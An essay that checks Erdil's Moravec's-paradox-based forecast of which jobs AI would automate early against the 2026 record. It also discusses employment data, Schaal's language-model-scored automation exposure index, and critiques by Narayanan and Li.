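Tests can show what an AI system does well today, but a student choosing a trade or a government preparing for job losses also needs to know what machines will do in ten or twenty years. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan says that the paradox, if true, would predict that AI will automate scientific research before it folds clothes. He doubts that the paradox can make such predictions. Erdil thinks it can, with some additions, and in December 2024 he published a list of jobs that can now be compared with what has happened since.

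### Erdil's forecast

Erdil expects machines to take over a task early if the best people are far better at it than the average person with the same training, if the skill is recent in evolutionary terms, and if developers can train AI on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. (The gap between people matters mainly as a sign that evolution has not refined the skill.) Four kinds of work came out as early:

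- **The abstract part of mathematics and science, including AI research.** The main obstacle was a lack of good data, which developers could overcome by paying people to produce it or by generating it.
- **Software engineering.** Websites such as GitHub hold a huge amount of code.
- **Novels, music and digital art**, where the audience does not insist on a human artist.
- **The parts of senior management that people can do remotely.** Here Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive, but people to keep the posts for social and legal reasons.

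Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later than any of these because their work takes dexterity. Working in person would not protect a job by itself. Erdil pointed out that teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but their work doesn't involve complex perception or movement.

The more common way to forecast is to extend current trends. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) accepts that this often works better for tasks AI can already partly do, but argues that it fails for tasks AI cannot do at all. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could specify step by step. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

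Erdil makes the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu started with the 20% of US work, measured by wages, that language models could affect. He assumed that automation would pay off for 23% of it and cut costs there by about 15%. Erdil reconstructs the sum roughly as follows:

0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of work

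4.6% × (1 / 0.85 − 1) ≈ 0.8%

The answer is bound to be small, because any task that AI could not yet do counts as zero.

### The record by December 2026

The table compares Erdil's list with what machines had done two years later. The last column shows the projected ten-year change in US employment for the broad occupational group that includes each job, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). The projected change for all jobs is +3.5%.

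| Erdil's forecast | What machines had done | Projected US jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Early: abstract mathematics and science | Solved open problems in mathematics, but fell short on whole research projects | +7.5% (science) |
| Early: software | Wrote nearly all the code at many companies | +7.3% (computing and mathematics) |
| Early: novels, music, digital art | Produced all three on request, with little good evidence on quality | +1.5% (arts, design, media and sports) |
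| Early: parts of management | Little good evidence | +6.2% |
| Late: mechanics, plumbers, surgeons | Did laundry and drove screws in contests, but remained unreliable in unfamiliar places | +5.4% (repair), +5.1% (construction), +8.0% (health practitioners) |

Mathematics is the clearest success, since AI had solved open research problems by July 2026. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues concluded that tasks requiring scientific skills were likely to resist language models, but Erdil argued in March 2025 that these tasks should be especially exposed, because evolution has not given people efficient methods for scientific reasoning. Erdil's forecast covered only the abstract part of research, though, and AI agents were still poor at inventing new training techniques in 2026.

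Erdil was also right about writing code. In an undated note, Narayanan, who is generally sceptical of dramatic claims about AI, says that AI writes basically all the code at many companies. But programmers were already using AI in December 2024, so anyone extending the trend would also have put software near the top of the list.

The forecast about manual work has held up so far, although none of the contest evidence concerns surgery. The three manual jobs would come last in only 1 of 35 random orderings of the seven items. The forecast is less impressive than those odds suggest, because the three manual jobs all require dexterity and people can do the other four mostly on a computer. The list is therefore close to a single guess, that machines would take over computer work before manual work, which a person could have made in 2024 by comparing chatbots with robots.

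Most of the list also fits the explanations based on data and automatic checking. Novels are a better test because the skill is recent and the data plentiful, but no program can check whether a novel is good. Erdil's rule puts them early, while a rule based only on automatic checking would put them late. Yearly blind comparisons of new novels by AI and by published authors would help settle the matter.

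Erdil's list leaves out the jobs where losses have been most visible. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) names customer service representatives and certain secretaries and salespeople. The Bureau expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, more than any other group. The supply of data may explain these losses, since offices produce a lot of text. They are probably not explained by a large gap between the best and the average worker, because an excellent receptionist is unlikely to do the work of ten average ones.

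### What has happened to jobs

AI can take over a task without replacing the people who used to do it. Narayanan notes that companies with AI-written code still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, with slightly higher average pay. These figures predate the strongest coding models, so they are better evidence about the early years of AI coding than about 2026.

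Exposure to AI is a poor guide to job losses. According to TechInformed, the Bureau's new classification puts web developers and customer service representatives in the same top exposure category, along with just over 200 other occupations. Customer service had the largest job losses in 2025, while the Bureau expects computing jobs in general to grow at twice the average rate.

The overall losses are still small. Bloomberg Tax reports that 18 occupations exposed to AI, with about 10 million jobs, shrank by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. If they had grown at that rate, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 US workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement.

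Such a survey misses people who never got a job, and the best evidence of harm is about them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) describes a study of US payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found no widespread displacement, but by June 2026 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports a similar split in US software, where job listings rose by 15% while young developers' employment fell by 20%.

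Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the declines among young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers rose in occupations that depend more on tacit knowledge. This fits the data account of the paradox better than the evolutionary one, because a junior and a senior accountant have the same evolutionary history. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before people widely used generative AI.

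The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections cannot settle whether employment will eventually change as Erdil forecasts. The Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical rate, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster, which is the case Erdil's forecast covers.

### An index based on the paradox

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, extended Erdil's ideas to the whole US labour market. Schaal used O\*NET, a government database that breaks more than 900 occupations into about 19,000 tasks, and had three language models (o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) give each task four scores from 0 to 2, where 2 means easiest to automate. The instructions included an example of each score.

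| Factor | Example of a 2 | Example of a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between trained workers | Developing trading algorithms | Drawing blood |
| Amount of digital data | Debugging software | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound |
| Tacit knowledge (less is easier) | Typing paper forms into a spreadsheet | Inspecting a venue for an event |
| The brain's advantage in efficiency (less is easier) | Writing software documentation | Repairing plumbing |

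Schaal averaged the four scores and the three models, then averaged the tasks in each occupation, counting core tasks twice. Suppose a job has a core task with scores of 2, 2, 1 and 2 and a minor task with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The task averages are 1.75 and 0.5, so the job scores:

(2 × 1.75 + 1 × 0.5) / 3 ≈ 1.33

Online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers, market research analysts and pharmacy technicians came out as the most exposed. The least exposed included riggers, power-line installers and oil-field labourers. Among broad categories, management, STEM and the sciences ranked highest, and maintenance, agriculture and construction lowest. (Schaal suspects that the pharmacy technicians are a mistake. Gemini rated jobs with "technician" in the title as far more exposed than the other two models did.)

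The index correlates at 0.72 with an earlier one by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 and human raters judge whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. The two indexes therefore share about 52% of their variation. Schaal reasonably takes this as a sign that the method gives similar results with quite different instructions, but it is not evidence that the scores are right. Language models learn from much the same text, so they may make the same mistakes about which jobs are hard to automate.

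The models applied Erdil's theory to short descriptions of the 19,000 tasks, and no machine attempted the tasks themselves. The models' instructions explained the theory and included the guidance that wide variation suggests a lack of evolutionary refinement. The models were also instructed to give a task with significant physical manipulation a 0 for the brain's advantage, which made construction very unlikely to rank high.

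To validate the theory, Schaal compares the ranking with Erdil's list of early jobs and finds them highly consistent. Since the index is an application of Erdil's essay, this mainly shows that the models followed instructions. Schaal concedes that the examples of debugging and documentation may have raised the scores for software, but replies that software engineers are not among the top five occupations. This only partly answers the problem, because plumbing was on Erdil's list of late jobs and the instructions gave it a 0.

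The tacit knowledge score has a different flaw. Schaal defines tacit knowledge in the usual way but instructs the models to judge whether a task needs years of training and seniority. Folding a shirt takes almost no training, so it would count as easy to automate on this measure even though it requires tacit knowledge.

Schaal published the scores in 2025, so they could still be tested as a forecast. In a few years, researchers could have AI systems and robots attempt a random sample of the tasks and see how well the scores predicted success. The index would also have to predict better than a much simpler rule, such as whether people do the task on a computer.

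### Alarm, false comfort and slow adoption

Narayanan thinks that such forecasts do harm. In his view, people who believe that reasoning is a separate skill and easy for computers infer too quickly from success at chess that computers could run a company or a government. They then warn of mass unemployment among office workers, or want to fund AI science at the expense of human scientists. The same people may see no need to prepare for robots because they consider robotics hard, but computer vision was also hard until deep learning transformed it around 2012.

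In January 2026, Narayanan described reasoning that could replace experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research as "still very much unsolved". That remains true of whole jobs, judging by Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work, but AI has since solved research problems in mathematics. Narayanan could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, as chess does. Even so, machines have turned out to reason well in part of scientific research, so some of what he called alarm was reasonable.

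Mass unemployment in offices has not arrived, which supports Narayanan's position. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) defends those who expect superintelligence soon, at least on where AI is heading. The remaining disagreement is largely about speed. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that people should take seriously the possibility of AI that builds better AI, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

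The warning about false comfort is harder to test, because eleven months without a breakthrough in robotics do not show that one is far off. Robots improved a great deal in 2026 but remained unreliable in unfamiliar homes. Examples of such comfort are easy to find. Alter (2026), in *In the age of AI*, recalls friends suggesting that children train as plumbers or electricians, and quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey on soaring demand for young pipe fitters. Fore (2026), in *Skilled trades leaders admit ‘nothing is future-proof’*, reports that leaders at Ford and the clothing company Carhartt, who have an interest in attracting recruits, expect AI to assist tradespeople rather than replace them.

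The advice is probably sound for the next few years. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, notes that plumbers are near the bottom of several exposure rankings, though software may take over their paperwork and planning. But a 20-year-old who becomes a plumber in 2026 may still be working in 2070. Under Erdil's rule, machines should take over plumbing after software and mathematics, but the rule doesn't specify how long after, and the gap could be five years or fifty.

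Narayanan proposes adapting to technology that already exists instead of trying to predict breakthroughs, because adoption is slow enough to leave time for this. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Waymo's cars were on public roads for more than 15 years before many policymakers took notice. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, similarly describes AI as "still a rounding error in everyday life".

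Events in 2026 support this only in part. AI-written code spread through many companies within about a year, because a firm can start using a new model without rebuilding anything. It has affected the number of programmers much more slowly. Robots are closer to the electricity example, since companies would have to manufacture, sell and maintain millions of them even after they worked well. That delay gives plumbers a better reason for confidence than Moravec's paradox does. Graduates looking for their first office job have had less time to adapt, because the gap in young people's employment opened within four years of ChatGPT's release.

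### Screen-based work that resists automation

Erdil's forecast comes close to dividing work into what people do on a computer and what they do with their hands. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that this division misses a large class of work that happens entirely on screens and is still hard to automate. An oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old with lung cancer reads the same scans as an AI system, but also has to work out what the patient wants and deal with a family that disagrees about how aggressive the treatment should be.

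"Metis" is a Greek word for practical knowledge gained from experience in a particular setting. Li distinguishes two kinds. An engineer's familiarity with how one company's servers tend to fail is hard to pass on, but AI can gradually learn it. An oncologist's knowledge of a patient's wishes is different, because those wishes take shape partly during their conversation. In Li's view, there is nothing to write down beforehand, so no amount of data would help.

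Li lists five features that make screen-based work resistant, each with an example in which it occurs alone.

| Feature | Li's example |
|---|---|
| Consequences that nobody can undo | A single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade |
| Relationships between people | Building agreement among a company's leaders on Slack and Zoom |
| Vague or disputed standards | Judging whether a project has made "reasonable progress" under a grant |
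| Opponents who adapt | Detecting AI-written spam on a hobby forum |
| Personal responsibility | Signing a routine tax return |

Several of these features do not prevent automation by themselves. The $500 million trade is algorithmic, so a machine already makes it. Spam filtering is also Li's opening example of a task that AI handles easily. Li's claim that the most resistant tasks combine at least three of the features is more plausible, but Li offers no experiment to show that AI does worse as the number of features rises.

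Li admits that AI may be fully capable of a task like the tax return, and that a person is needed only because the law requires someone to answer for it. That is a good reason to expect the job to stay human, and it resembles Erdil's point about senior managers, but it does not show a limit on what AI can do. The oncologist's case is less clear, because an AI system could also talk to the patient and respond to what it learned. A trial could test whether patients would accept this and whether they would be worse off.

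Li's account does help explain why AI may change a profession unevenly. In law, AI already does much of the searching through documents for evidence, while trial strategy and mediation depend on relationships and judgement. Lowrey reports that demand for legal associates in their twenties has plummeted, as one would expect if junior lawyers did most of the searching. Narayanan expects the same pattern elsewhere, with AI doing whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task and people doing the work between those tasks.

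Li concedes that individual tasks can move to AI, as simple tax preparation largely has, but calls the category permanent because it comes from how societies assign trust and responsibility. Societies can also change how they assign them. For example, a legislature could allow software to sign tax returns, which would hand that task over without any advance in AI.
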